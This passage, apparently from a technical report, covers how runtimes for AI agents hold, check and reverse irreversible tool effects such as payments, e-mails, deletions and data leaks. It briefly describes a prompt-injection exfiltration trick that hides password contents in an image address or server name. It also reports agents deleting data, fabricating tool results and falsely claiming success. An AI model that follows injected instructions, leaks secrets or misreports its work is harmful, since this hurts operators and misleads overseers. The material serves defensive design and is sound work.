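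Software packages are harder to take back because other programs use them automatically. A developer publishes a package in a registry, a public store from which other developers' machines download code. Withdrawing the package stops new downloads from that registry, but machines that already have the package keep it, and its code may have run during installation. Withdrawal can also break projects that depend on the package. In 2016 a developer withdrew left-pad, a tiny package in the npm registry, and builds of many other projects failed. If an agent has published a faulty version, releasing a corrected one is usually safer than withdrawing it, unless the faulty version is dangerous to run.

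### The last moment to stop each effect

An agent's developer needs to know the event after which nobody can stop an effect. That event usually happens on the other party's side, and the agent may not be notified.

| Effect | Last moment to stop it | What remains possible afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail | Before the receiving server accepts the message | A correction, or a request to delete it |
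| Card payment, authorised only | Before the merchant captures the money | A refund |
| Bank transfer | Before the bank passes it to the payment system | A request to return the money |
| Deletion at a cloud provider | The end of the provider's deletion delay, or the call itself if there is none | Restoring a backup kept elsewhere |
| Published code | Before the call that publishes it | A corrected version, a warning or a withdrawal |
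| Disclosed data | Before the request leaves the operator's network | Replacing a secret; for other data, a request to delete it |

An e-mail may wait in the operator's own mail server before it goes out, and an administrator can delete it there, but the wait is often only seconds. If the recipients are at three companies, the server makes a separate transfer to each, so stopping it halfway can leave one company with the message and two without. Many agents instead send mail through an outside provider's web service. The provider then controls the queue, and the last chance to stop the message is at the tool call itself unless the provider offers a delay.

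Card payments come closest to two-phase commit. The customer's bank sets the amount aside at authorisation, and the merchant claims it at capture. The merchant can cancel the authorisation before capture, and no money moves. Unlike a prepared transaction, an authorisation expires if the merchant does nothing.

The merchant controls the capture, so this helps only an agent that works for the merchant. A shop's agent can authorise a payment when the order arrives and wait to capture it until a person has checked the order. The travel agent in the trip example is paying, so once it has submitted the card details, it can only ask the hotel to cancel or refund. Even an authorisation that is later cancelled can cause harm, because the customer can't spend the $300 while the bank is holding it.

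How long a bank transfer can be stopped depends on the payment system. Some systems process payments in batches, so the sending bank may have hours to cancel one. Instant payments leave almost no time. Once the money has arrived, the sending bank usually has to ask for it back, and a recipient who has already withdrawn it may have nothing to return. If a payment doesn't need to arrive today, the agent can schedule it for the next working day. The bank will normally cancel a scheduled payment on request, so the operator has time to check it.

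How long a cloud deletion can be undone may depend on how the request is made. Railway's 48-hour delay did not cover the older interface that the PocketOS agent called, so an operator should test the delay with the same call the agent would use. Some calls also delete more than their names suggest. If an agent deletes the only copy of an encryption key, all data encrypted with that key, including backups, becomes unreadable.

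Providers set the length of these windows and can change it, so the runtime should take the deadline it records from the provider's response or current terms.

### Read-only calls that disclose information

A tool call that only reads data can still be irreversible, because the request itself carries information. Suppose an agent helping a company plan a secret takeover searches the web for the target's name together with "merger approval". The search company now has the query, perhaps linked to the buyer's network address, and the agent's operator can't delete it from the search company's records.

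An agent also discloses data it cannot take back when it pastes a customer's details into an online address checker or sends a contract to an outside translation service. An attacker can cause such a disclosure, for example with a web page that tells the agent to load an image whose address ends with the contents of a password file. To the runtime, this is a request to fetch an image, but the request carries the passwords to the attacker's server. Blocking the connection may not be enough if the secret is in the server's name, because the computer looks up the name through other servers before connecting, and that lookup can reach the attacker.

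The Model Context Protocol's read-only label indicates whether a tool changes its environment, but not what a request to it reveals. A runtime should therefore treat any call that sends arguments outside the system as a possible disclosure. Session rules such as Tallam's, which tighten once the agent has read something confidential, should cover these calls as well as messages, perhaps with exceptions for approved services.

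Incoming information is a little easier to handle, because a runtime can remove a document from an agent's context. But copies may remain in the agent's saved notes, in messages to other agents and in the runtime's logs. If another company hosts the model, that company also received the document as part of the context, and how long it keeps the document depends on its terms.

### Replacing a leaked secret

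An operator cannot make a leaked password or access key secret again, but can usually make it useless by revoking it. To avoid an outage, the operator creates a new key, gives it to the programs that need it and then revokes the old one. This leaves the old key working for longer, so if someone is already misusing it, it is better to revoke it first and accept that some programs will stop.

Revoking a key doesn't undo what somebody did with it. If the agent posts a key at 10:00 and the operator revokes it at 11:00, anyone who found it had up to an hour to copy data or create more keys. The operator also has to read the logs for that hour and revoke any new keys. Programs may still have access they obtained with the old key, and *Always-On Agents* warns that a cached credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to end.

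Keys that expire automatically limit the damage from a leak before anyone notices it. In Tallam's architecture, each permission an agent holds has an expiry time, after which the agent can't use it. With a key that lasts 15 minutes, the exposure in the example would have ended by 10:15. However, the runtime has to keep issuing new keys, and to do so it needs a longer-lasting credential that must stay out of the agent's reach.

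Most confidential information can't be replaced after a leak the way an access key can. A company can't change everyone's salary because an agent sent the payroll to a supplier, and a patient can't get a new medical history. The operator can ask the recipient to delete the file and tell the people concerned so that they can protect themselves, but it can't check whether the recipient has kept a copy.

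## Holding outside effects until the work is checked

When a runtime holds an agent's outside effects in a queue, its builder has to decide who or what checks the work that produced them, what the agent sees while it waits, and which effects are worth having a person review.

### The outbox pattern

Programmers of business software already use such a queue, though for a different reason. Suppose a shop's program saves an order in its database and then tells the warehouse to pack it. If the program crashes between the two steps, the warehouse never hears about the order. Telling the warehouse first doesn't help, because a crash would then leave it packing goods for an order the shop has no record of. With the outbox pattern, the program never contacts the warehouse itself:

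1. In one database transaction, the program saves the order and adds the warehouse's message to a table called the outbox.
2. The database commits both or neither.
3. A separate program reads the table, sends each message and marks it as sent.

If the sending program crashes after sending a message but before marking it as sent, it sends the message again when it restarts. Each message therefore carries an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service detect and ignore repeats.

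The shop can release a message as soon as the order commits, because a programmer decided in advance that every saved order needs one. With an agent, the decision to send may be a mistake, so the runtime has to hold the message longer. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the outbox as the closest production counterpart to Atomix, which extends the idea to e-mails, web services and other calls that don't go through a database.

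### How Atomix decides when to release

In Atomix, a transaction is a group of tool calls that should take effect together, such as the bookings and the e-mail for one trip. A programmer writes a short adapter for each tool, which labels the tool's effects and names the resources that a call touches, such as a particular booking. The runtime then handles each transaction in six steps:

1. Record. The runtime gives the transaction a number, called its epoch, and later transactions get higher numbers. It notes every resource the agent reads, with its current version, and every effect the agent requests.
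2. Run or hold. Calls that somebody can cancel run immediately, and the agent gets the real reply. Local file changes wait in a staging area. Irreversible calls, such as e-mails and transfers, wait at the adapter, and the agent gets a reply that the call is queued.
3. Seal. When all the calls have returned, the orchestrator (the program that coordinates the agents) declares the transaction complete. If a call tries to add anything later, the runtime aborts the transaction.
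4. Wait for earlier work. The runtime checks that no earlier transaction on the same resources is still unfinished.
5. Check for changes. If a resource has a newer version than the one the agent read, the runtime aborts the transaction, and the agent tries again.
6. Release or abort. If the operator has supplied a final check, the runtime runs it. It then releases the held calls, or discards them and cancels the bookings that went through.

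The condition in step 4 is that a transaction *T* may commit only when

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* in R(*T*).

Here R(*T*) is the set of resources that *T* read or changes, and *e*(*T*) is the highest epoch among its recorded reads and effects. The frontier of a resource *r*, written frontier(*r*), shows how far earlier work on *r* has finished. The orchestrator raises it to a value *e* only after every transaction on *r* with an epoch below *e* has committed or aborted.

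Suppose transaction 7 is moving a hotel booking from Friday to Saturday while another agent, in transaction 8, reads the same booking and writes the guest an e-mail about Friday. Transaction 8 finishes first. The booking's frontier is still 7, so the e-mail waits. Transaction 7 then commits, which gives the booking a new version, and the orchestrator raises the frontier to 8. Transaction 8 now meets the condition in step 4, but it fails step 5 because it read the old version. The runtime discards the e-mail, and the agent writes a new one about Saturday.

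Each resource has its own frontier, so agents working on other bookings don't have to wait. When Mohammadi's team replaced the separate frontiers with a single one, 64 agents working on unrelated resources waited an average of 2.4 seconds per task, compared with no wait before. The orchestrator has to raise the frontiers correctly, though. In a test that deliberately raised them too early, all 200 transactions committed out of order. Raising them too late only makes transactions wait.

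### The trip with the e-mail held

In the trip example, suppose the agent writes the itinerary e-mail before it tries to book the car. Atomix books the $420 flight and the $300 hotel room immediately, and the agent receives real booking references. Atomix holds the e-mail and reports to the agent that it is queued.

If the car company confirms, the orchestrator seals the transaction, the checks pass and the traveller gets an e-mail about the trip. If the car booking fails, Atomix cancels the hotel and then the flight, recovers $675 and discards the unsent e-mail. The $45 cancellation fee is still lost, and Atomix reports it to the operator as residue.

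A builder could hold back the hotel booking too, which would save the $45 if the car booking failed. But the room could sell out in the meantime, and the agent would have no booking reference to put in the e-mail.

Atomix doesn't check whether the trip is the right one, so the operator has to write that check. If the agent books everything successfully in the wrong city, all the conditions hold and the e-mail goes out. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 22 invalid requests. Atomix committed all 22 until they added a final check that recognised the errors, after which it committed none.

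### Testing Atomix

To test holding, the team ran a workflow that mixed reversible calls with an e-mail to a real mail receiver, then made each transaction fail so that the e-mail should not go out. They used five causes of failure: a tool error, a timeout, an outdated read, a veto by the final check, and the agent dropping one plan for another. They ran each method 100 times per cause, for 500 runs per method.

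| Method | Invalid e-mails sent, out of 500 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 | 0–0.74% |
| Try-confirm-cancel: separate calls to reserve, confirm and cancel | 0 | 0–0.74% |
| Locks, a log and rollback, with a rule that holds e-mails | 0 | 0–0.74% |
| Checkpoint replay: restore the agent's state and repeat its calls | 200 | 36–44% |
| Atomix with the e-mail tool mislabelled | 300 | 56–64% |
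| Sagas: send immediately and compensate afterwards | 400 | 76–83% |
| No protection | 500 | 99.3–100% |

Every method also delivered all 500 valid e-mails in a matching test, so Atomix didn't get its zero by blocking everything.

The confidence intervals make the results look more precise than they are. In each of five situations, a method sent either all of the invalid e-mails or none, so the 500 runs amount to five cases repeated 100 times. Sagas sent 80% of the invalid e-mails because they failed in four of the five situations, and a different choice of situations could have given a different percentage. The zero is the result that matters. It follows from the design, because a call held at the adapter can't reach the mail server, but it applies only if the adapter labelled the call correctly before it went out.

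Two simpler methods also sent no unwanted e-mail once the team had written the e-mail code these methods need. One was try-confirm-cancel. The other borrows its locks, log and rollback from the system described in *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025). Mohammadi and colleagues write that both methods leak messages when the builder has set them up only for databases. Their detailed results show this only for try-confirm-cancel; the locking method sent no unwanted e-mail in that test either.

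Atomix's claimed advantage is that it needs less code per tool, about 17 lines compared with 50 for try-confirm-cancel and 30 for the locking method. But it also needs about 500 lines of shared code, compared with 115 for try-confirm-cancel and 168 for locking. On those figures, Atomix takes less code overall than try-confirm-cancel with 12 or more tools, and less than locking with 26 or more. An operator whose agent has one e-mail tool and one payment tool could reasonably choose a simpler method.

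In a separate test of 200 runs, wrong labels in the adapters released 17 irreversible effects, and adapters that listed too few resources allowed 66 conflicting changes. Listing too many resources caused no errors, so a programmer who is unsure should list more.

Another experiment tested whether agents still finish their work when tools fail. GPT-4.1 worked on customer-service tasks from the τ-bench retail set while the test program made tool calls fail at random. A run counted as a success if the agent completed the task and left no duplicates or residue. With a 30% chance of failure per call and 30 tasks per method, Atomix succeeded in 57% (interval 37–75%), checkpoint replay in 53% (34–72%), and the other six methods in 0–7%.

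Atomix and checkpoint replay therefore scored too close together on this measure to tell which is better. In a larger comparison, with a 10% failure rate and 114 runs each, Atomix scored 58.8% and replay 53.5%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Atomix's advantage over replay is that it doesn't send the e-mail again.

Atomix's lead over the other methods also depends on how faults are spread over time. Real faults often come in bursts, for example when a service goes down for a minute. With faults grouped this way, at about 12% overall, Atomix succeeded in 67% of runs and an agent with no protection in 60%. The runs with a 30% failure rate were a stress test, and few operators would keep using tools that failed so often.

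### Judging the whole task

Atomix waits until a group of calls is complete, but by itself it doesn't check how the calls combine. Cordon does check this, so it can catch cases like the outage report that leaks an access key.

Cordon gives every tool result an identifier and records a link whenever the agent uses one result to produce another. In the outage example, the links run from the logs to the summary and from the summary to the message. Before releasing anything, Cordon follows these links and applies its rules. One rule forbids any unauthorised path from a result that contains a secret to an outside destination. This rule catches the leak even if the summary no longer contains the text of the key, whereas a filter that searches messages for keys would miss it. Depending on the outcome of these checks, Cordon releases the held messages and saves the file changes, discards everything,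 or holds one action until a person approves it.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 45 workflows with several tool calls each, all designed to end in a harmful effect. In some, the harm was hard to spot from a single call. In one, for example, the agent ran a routine-looking helper command that added data to the machine's remote-login settings. An agent without protection caused the harm in all 45 workflows. Adapters modelled on existing defences, such as permission rules and output filters, stopped 14 in time, detected 5 only after the harm was done and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit.

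The score of 45 out of 45 is limited evidence, because the same researchers wrote the rules and built the workflows, around five kinds of risk that the rules cover. The adapters only imitated existing defences, and all the runs used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Since every workflow was harmful, the test also doesn't measure how often Cordon would stop harmless work. That could be a problem, because everything a model has read may influence what it writes next. A system that recorded every such influence would treat nearly every later message as suspect after the model read one secret file. On harmless tasks from two standard benchmarks, agents did as well with Cordon as without it (90.0% with and 87.5% without on one, 100% for both on the other), but the paper doesn't report how many approvals those tasks needed.

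In the harmful workflows, Cordon requested 36 to 45 approvals, or about one per task. When every request was approved, the average task took 31.35 seconds, compared with 25.55 seconds without Cordon. When every request was rejected, the average task took 23.64 seconds because the agent stopped earlier.

Cordon's rules describe what must not happen, but a program can also compare the result with a statement of what should happen. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a runtime that does this, EffectMatch, and describe it in *Beyond Approved Actions*. In their example, a company approves changing an invoice from pending to paid, but the database update also sets off a trigger that adds a notification nobody approved. EffectMatch makes the update inside an open transaction, lists all the resulting changes, finds the extra one and rolls back both the update and the notification.

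A test of EffectMatch added hidden changes to 27 runs across three database tasks. EffectMatch rejected all 27, while a rule that inspected only the command let them all through. In 206 business tasks, EffectMatch accepted all 618 correct runs and none of the incorrect ones, but the researchers had given it the right answers, saved from earlier correct runs. The method suits work where a program can calculate the result in advance, such as a refund under fixed rules. It can't easily check whether a letter to a customer is accurate and polite, because nobody has an approved letter to compare it with.

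### What the agent sees while it waits

An agent often needs the result of one call to make the next. While the runtime holds a payment, the agent has no receipt number to put in an e-mail, and a supplier can't answer a question that hasn't been sent. Atomix avoids part of this problem by making cancellable bookings immediately. For other calls, the builder can divide the task into phases, check each one and release its effects before the next begins. Shorter phases give the agent real replies sooner, but an error found in phase 3 comes too late to stop an e-mail released after phase 1. If only a reference number is missing, the runtime can leave a blank in the held e-mail and fill it in when the payment goes through.

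A placeholder reply can also mislead the agent. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested agents with tool replies that contained no usable value. Agents invented the missing value in up to 46.5% of cases when the reply reported success, depending on the kind of reply and the instructions, but in at most 1.2% when it reported an error. A queued e-mail is neither a success nor an error, so the reply should state that the runtime hasn't sent the message and that no confirmation exists yet.

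Agents also tend to assume that a call has finished its task once it returns. According to *RECEIPT* (2026), telling agents the real state of the programs they had started reduced false claims of success from 34 to 9 across five models. The mistake can also lead to wrong actions in other tools. In a case from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent treated an unconfirmed flight booking as complete and created two real calendar entries marked as confirmed.

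The runtime should hold any later effect that depends on a held one, so that, for example, a booking and the calendar entries that depend on it go through together or not at all. It should also tell the agent what happened to the held effects. Otherwise the agent may tell its user that it sent an e-mail that a reviewer deleted before it went out.

### Releasing several effects, and calls that avoid the queue

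To avoid partial commits, where one held effect goes out and the next fails, Atomix retries a failed release a limited number of times before it stops. The builder can also reduce the damage by putting messages that describe other effects last. Atomix releases effects in the order the agent requested them, so if the agent e-mails a supplier that "we have paid you today" and then requests the transfer, the e-mail goes out first, and it is false if the bank refuses the transfer.

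The runtime holds only the calls that pass through it. An agent that can run shell commands can send an e-mail with a few lines of code, bypassing the adapter for the e-mail tool. Cordon's prototype runs commands without network access by default. If a tool declares that it needs the network, its traffic goes through a program that allows only listed addresses. EffectMatch does not start an operation if it finds a route to a lasting change that it can neither observe nor block.

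Operators can get much of this protection by keeping passwords and access tokens for outside services in the runtime, where the agent can't read them. The agent's own code then can't send mail from the company's account or pay from its bank account. That code could still post data to a public website, so the network restriction is still needed.

### Holds on the provider's side

Some outside services can hold an effect themselves. In the try-confirm-cancel pattern, a service offers three calls. "Try" reserves what the customer wants, "confirm" makes the reservation final, and "cancel" releases it. The reservation usually expires if the customer neither confirms nor cancels. Card authorisation and capture work this way.

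If the airline, the hotel and the car company all offered it, the operator would avoid the $45 cancellation fee, as with two-phase commit. The agent would also have real reservation numbers while it waited, which a queue inside the runtime can't provide.

Since one confirmation may fail after others have succeeded, the runtime should start with the reservation that is cheapest to cancel. In the example, it would confirm the flight first, because it is fully refundable for 24 hours, and the hotel last. If the car company then withdrew its offer, the operator could still cancel the flight and get the full $420 back. All the confirmations have to arrive before the first reservation expires, so a one-hour reservation won't work if the reviewer doesn't approve the bookings until the next morning.

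Few services offer all three calls, and the builder has to write code for each one that does. Ordinary e-mail has no equivalent. The nearest substitute is for the agent to save a draft in the operator's mailbox, which a person or the runtime then sends or deletes.

### What a check is worth

For each held effect, the operator can check automatically, wait for a while in case a problem appears, or ask a person. Expected loss, which is the chance of a mistake multiplied by its cost, gives a way to compare them. If 1% of an agent's payments are wrong and each wrong payment loses $400 for good, the average loss is 0.01 × $400 = $4 per payment. A review that costs more than $4 can't pay for itself, and since reviewers miss things, the limit is lower. Review is worth its cost only if

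*c* × *p* × *L* > *k*,

where *c* is the share of mistakes that the reviewer catches, *p* the chance of a mistake, *L* the loss and *k* the cost of the review.

Suppose a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour and a careful review takes three minutes, or $3. If 1% of $400 payments are mistakes and each mistake loses the full amount, the reviewer has to catch at least 75% of the mistakes to break even. At the same error rate, a reviewer who catches 90% makes review worthwhile for payments above about $333.

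The table applies this to 200 such payments a day, two of which are wrong on average. The share of mistakes stopped in each row is an assumption, except in the row on eight-second approvals.

| Check | Mistakes stopped | Cost of checking per day | Remaining loss per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $0 | $800 | $800 |
| Send a day later; somebody may notice | 20% | Almost nothing | $640 | $640 |
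| Careful review of every payment | 90% | $600 | $80 | $680 |
| The same review by a tired person | 60% | $600 | $320 | $920 |
| Approval in eight seconds each | 60% | $26 | $320 | $346 |
| A program flags 10 payments, which a person reviews carefully | 72% | $30 | $224 | $254 |

A tired reviewer is worse than no reviewer here, because the review costs $600 and saves $480. The last row has the best result because a program compares each payment with its invoice and a person looks only at the ones that don't match. Here the program is assumed to flag 80% of the mistakes and the person to catch 90% of those.

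The eight-second figures come from an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). People who approved every action spent 142 seconds on 18 actions and blocked 60% of those that went beyond the assigned task. Those actions were visibly out of place, such as a public post that nobody had requested. A person would rarely spot a wrong digit in an account number in eight seconds, so the row is too optimistic for payments.

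Delaying an action takes little effort, but it helps only if a problem is discovered before the delay ends. For example, a later step of the task may fail, or a customer may write in. A delay works for paying a supplier invoice due next week, but not for booking the last seat on a flight, which someone else may take in the meantime.

The worst case can also be much worse than the average. If the agent reads the wrong column of a spreadsheet, it may get all 200 payments wrong on the same day and lose $80,000. A daily limit on unapproved payments caps such a loss. The 1% error rate is also uncertain, because an agent that has made 100 payments without a mistake could still have an error rate of up to about 3%, which would triple the expected loss to $12.

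### Approval fatigue

The calculation depends on reviewers paying attention, and there is good evidence that they often don't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions went ahead without individual review, in many cases because users had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and becoming less careful over time.

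Reducing the number of prompts doesn't automatically make people more careful. Yan divided 113 people without a software background into three groups that supervised the same simulated day. One group was asked to approve every action. Another saw only the actions a model picked out. The third set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money.

| Group | Prompts per person | Out-of-scope actions approved when asked |
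|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| Saw what a model picked out | 10.0 | 46% |
| Set standing rules | 10.9 | 67% |

People with standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the requests they received. Having set a rule may have made them feel protected, but the study doesn't establish the reason. Yan added some participants to that group later, so the groups weren't fully random, and nobody risked real money. Still, people in every group approved at least 40% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about, even though the session was too short for much fatigue to build up.

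Isolation can safely remove many approval prompts. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code when commands inside an isolated environment run without approval. Reviewers can then focus on effects that leave the environment, which are the ones worth holding. For those effects, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often let users choose only between repeated prompts and a model that decides with little or no user control.

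### What a person should approve

A held queue lets the operator ask once about a group of effects instead of at every call. For the trip, a reviewer could see the flight, hotel, car and e-mail on one screen, with the total price and cancellation terms. The queue also helps with cases such as the leaked key. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action. The reviewer of that message needs to see that its text came from logs containing a key.

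If the user approves the work only once, at the end, a mistake in the first step may already have spoiled hours of work. In interviews for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), seven of eight participants were dissatisfied with agents that ask for confirmation only at the end. Asking at the end of each phase is a reasonable compromise, and the agent already has to work in phases to get real replies.

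The runtime must also release exactly what the person approved. An approval means little if the agent can edit the held e-mail afterwards. In Zhang and colleagues' design, each approval covers one execution, is tied to its exact content and the state of the data at the time of approval, and expires. Suppose a manager approves a payment, but the company blocks the supplier before the payment goes out. The approval is no longer valid, and the runtime has to ask again. Once a payment has gone out, the same approval can't authorise another one.

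## Reversing completed steps with compensating actions

Holding an action back works only if its effect can wait, so it doesn't work for a booking whose reference the agent needs for its next step. A reviewer may also approve a payment that is found the next day to be wrong. The operator then has to counter a completed step with a new action. If a task has several completed steps, somebody has to decide which ones to counter, in what order and with what information.

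### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem wanted to break up long database transactions, which keep other users waiting and often fail. According to an analysis they cite, the frequency of deadlocks (transactions blocking each other) grows with the fourth power of a transaction's size, so doubling the size makes them about 16 times as frequent. In a saga, the programmer splits the work into steps T1, T2, …, Tn, each of which commits by itself, and writes a compensating transaction Ci for each step Ti. The system then guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

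- T1, T2, …, Tn, if every step succeeds.
- T1, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1, if the saga stops after step j, where j is less than n.

Tn needs no compensation because the saga ends when Tn commits. If a step fails partway, the database cancels that step itself, so only the completed steps need compensating.

Garcia-Molina and Salem use the term "backward recovery" for running the compensations in reverse order. This depends on a log. As in Gray's sketch, the system logs each step's compensating transaction and its inputs when the step commits. If the machine crashes partway through the compensations, the system reads the log after the restart and runs the remaining ones.

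Forward recovery finishes the saga instead. The program sets save-points, which store its state between steps. Suppose a six-step saga has a save-point after T1, and the machine crashes after T2 commits. The system runs C2, returns to the save-point and runs T2 again. If there is another save-point after T3 and the machine crashes again after T5, the full sequence is T1, T2, C2, T2, T3, T4, T5, C5, C4, T4, T5, T6. With a save-point before every step, and no command for aborting the saga, the system never needs a compensation. Forward recovery works only if every step eventually succeeds when the system retries it.

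Sagas give up isolation, so other users can see the finished steps while the rest are still running. In one of Garcia-Molina and Salem's examples, a program takes money out of one account, keeps the amount in its own memory and pays it into another account two steps later. An audit that runs in between finds money missing. They solve this by storing the amount in a table of money in transit, which the audit also counts. An agent's runtime can do something similar by marking the flight as provisional in the company's calendar and expense system until the whole trip is booked.

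### Reversing the trip

In the trip example, T1 books the flight, T2 the hotel and T3 the car, and T4 sends the itinerary. T3 fails, so the runtime runs C2, which cancels the hotel, and then C1, which cancels the flight. The $45 cancellation fee remains as residue.

C2, which cancels the hotel booking, needs the hotel's confirmation number. The hotel first provides that number in its reply, so the runtime has to copy it from there into its log, along with the account that made the booking. The arguments of the original call, such as the dates and room type, may match several bookings, and cancelling the wrong one would harm another traveller.

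The order of compensating actions matters when a later step relies on an earlier one. Suppose the agent also paid for an extra bag under the flight booking. If the runtime cancels the flight first, the airline may close the booking, and the request to refund the bag may fail because its booking no longer exists. Cancelling the bag first avoids this.

The flight and the hotel don't depend on each other, so the runtime can cancel them in either order or at the same time. Garcia-Molina and Salem allow this for steps that ran in parallel. If the flight's free cancellation ends in four minutes and the hotel's website is slow, the runtime should cancel the flight first, because strict reverse order could cost $420. The runtime should cancel independent steps in order of their deadlines, and default to reverse order when it doesn't know which steps depend on each other.

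### When a compensation is correct

A compensation often can't just write back the old value, because other people may have changed it in the meantime. Suppose an airline has sold 40 seats, the agent books the 41st and another customer books the 42nd. Writing 40 back into the database would drop the other customer's booking from the count, so the compensation should subtract one instead, which leaves 41.

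Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, gave an exact definition of what a compensation should achieve. Let T be the transaction to undo, CT its compensating transaction, and dep(T) the transactions that read something T wrote. Starting from a state S, let X(S) be the state after T, dep(T) and CT have all run, and Y(S) a state that dep(T) alone would have produced. The compensation is sound if

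X(S) = Y(S),

which means that the database ends up as though T had never run. They show that this holds if every operation in CT commutes with every operation in dep(T), so that swapping their order makes no difference. "Add 1" and "subtract 1" commute, but "write 40" and "add 1" don't.

Their airline example shows how easily soundness fails. A flight has 100 seats, 95 of them reserved, and the airline has refused 10 requests. T reserves the last five seats. Another customer asks for three, and the system refuses. CT then cancels T's reservation, which leaves 95 seats reserved and 11 refusals. Without T, the customer would have got the three seats, leaving 98 reserved and 10 refusals. The compensation is therefore unsound, but Korth and colleagues consider it acceptable, and most airlines would probably agree. They also define weaker forms of soundness, in which the final state only has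 to keep certain properties, such as having no more reservations than seats.

They also set three rules for any compensating transaction:

- If nobody else has used what T changed, running CT must leave it exactly as it was before T.
- Other transactions must see the state either before CT or after it, and never a half-finished compensation.
- If dep(T) established some useful condition that also held at the start, CT must not break it.

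A builder can apply these rules to compensations in the operator's own database. With an outside service, the rules can fail. The hotel's $45 fee breaks the rule about leaving things exactly as they were, even if nobody else has noticed the booking. Korth and colleagues leave out actions such as dispensing money, so their results don't cover much of what an agent does with outside services. The survey *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* found many competing formalisms and no standard theory of compensation.

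### The pivot

Some steps have no compensating action. In a saga, the "pivot" is the step after which the saga can only go forward. Engineers put the steps they can compensate before the pivot, and after it only steps that will succeed if retried enough times.

Suppose the trip also needs a $60 train ticket that the railway won't refund. If the agent buys the ticket before trying to book the car, the failed car booking leaves a residue of $105 instead of $45. If the agent buys it after the car booking, the only step left is the itinerary e-mail, which the runtime can keep trying to send. The e-mail comes last because it can't be compensated for reliably either, as the sagas in Atomix's test showed.

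If a task has two irreversible steps and either can fail, no order is safe. The operator then needs a provider that offers a provisional reservation for one of the steps, or a person who accepts the risk.

An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the runtime has to enforce the pivot by holding an irreversible call until the agent declares that it has no other steps left that could fail. If the agent discovers a missing booking after this declaration, it is already past the pivot, and the runtime should ask a person what to do.

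### Who finds the compensation

Garcia-Molina and Salem assumed that a programmer had written each compensation in advance. Systems for agents find them in different ways:

| System | Who finds the compensation | What starts the rollback |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | A language model, while it sets up the workflow | A failed step |
| RAC | A developer or the tool's author, or a language model if neither has named one | A failed call, after retries and an alternative have also failed |
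| STRATUS | An undo agent, from a stack of executed actions | A worse severity score |

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) describes a system that coordinates several agents and records the data they work on, each operation's inputs and results, and the dependencies between operations. The dependencies form a graph in which operation B depends on operation A under a stated condition. If A fails, the system follows the graph to find which later operations it has to compensate or plan again. In the paper's example of guests travelling to a wedding, a traffic alert affects one person's route and two of that person's errands, but the other guests' plans can stay the same.

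Using a dependency graph is better than cancelling every step in reverse order because it can leave the unaffected steps alone. But this depends on the system finding every dependency. If the system misses that a traveller chose a hotel for being close to the airport, it will keep the hotel booking after the flight changes to another airport.

Chang and Geng also overstate what compensation can do when they write that a sequence of operations ends either in a committed new state or in a "coherently compensated return to the original state". In the trip example, compensation does not restore the original state because it does not recover the $45.

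### How RAC works

RAC relies less on the model. It records every tool call in a log outside the agent, and it can be added to an existing agent without changing the agent's code. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* describes these steps:

1. Before a tool runs, RAC writes the call to the log and marks it as pending.
2. If the call succeeds, RAC stores the result and marks the call as completed.
3. If the call fails, RAC uses the error code and a language model to judge whether the fault is temporary. If so, it retries the call, waiting between attempts.
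4. If retrying doesn't help, RAC asks a language model for an alternative tool call and runs it.
5. If that fails too, RAC rebuilds the order of the completed calls from the log and reverses it. For each call, it finds the compensating tool, works out the inputs and runs it.
6. RAC adds a summary of the failure and the rollback to the agent's context, and the agent carries on from there.

Step 6 helps the agent with the rest of its task. In an example from the paper, one agent has to change a customer's flight and hotel, and a second agent then charges a change fee. The hotel change fails, so RAC reverses the flight change. The second agent reads the summary and can decide not to charge the fee.

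RAC looks for the compensating tool in the agent's configuration, where the developer can declare it, and in the tool's own Model Context Protocol definition. The RAC team proposes adding a label to that definition, `x-compensation-tool`, that names another tool on the same server. For `book_flight`, the value would be `cancel_flight`. None of the protocol's four hints identifies a compensating tool. A label from an untrusted server needs as much caution as the hints do, because RAC will run the tool it names during a rollback.

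If nobody has declared a pair, RAC uses a language model to find one. It also uses the model to identify where the inputs come from if the declaration doesn't include them. So the rollback is fully deterministic only if somebody has declared both the pairs and the inputs.

### What RAC leaves out

If RAC finds no compensating tool, it treats the original tool as having no side effects. The team chose this so that harmless calls wouldn't raise errors. A print command, for example, has no compensating tool, and stopping at every such command would make agents unusable. But a bank transfer or a sent e-mail may not have one either. RAC would skip these during the rollback and could then report that it had reversed everything.

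Labelling each tool by whether its effects can be reversed solves most of this problem. During rollback, the runtime can safely skip read-only tools. If a tool changes something and has no compensating action, the runtime should list its effect as not undone.

RAC also rolls back the whole task. In the trip example, if it couldn't get a car another way, it would cancel both the flight and the hotel, even if the traveller would rather keep them. The team argues that partial compensation would rarely succeed where retries and alternatives have failed, and leaves it to future work. A spending limit in the runtime should apply to the alternatives in step 4 as well as to the agent's own calls, because the model might replace a $50 rental car with a $200 one.

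### Testing RAC

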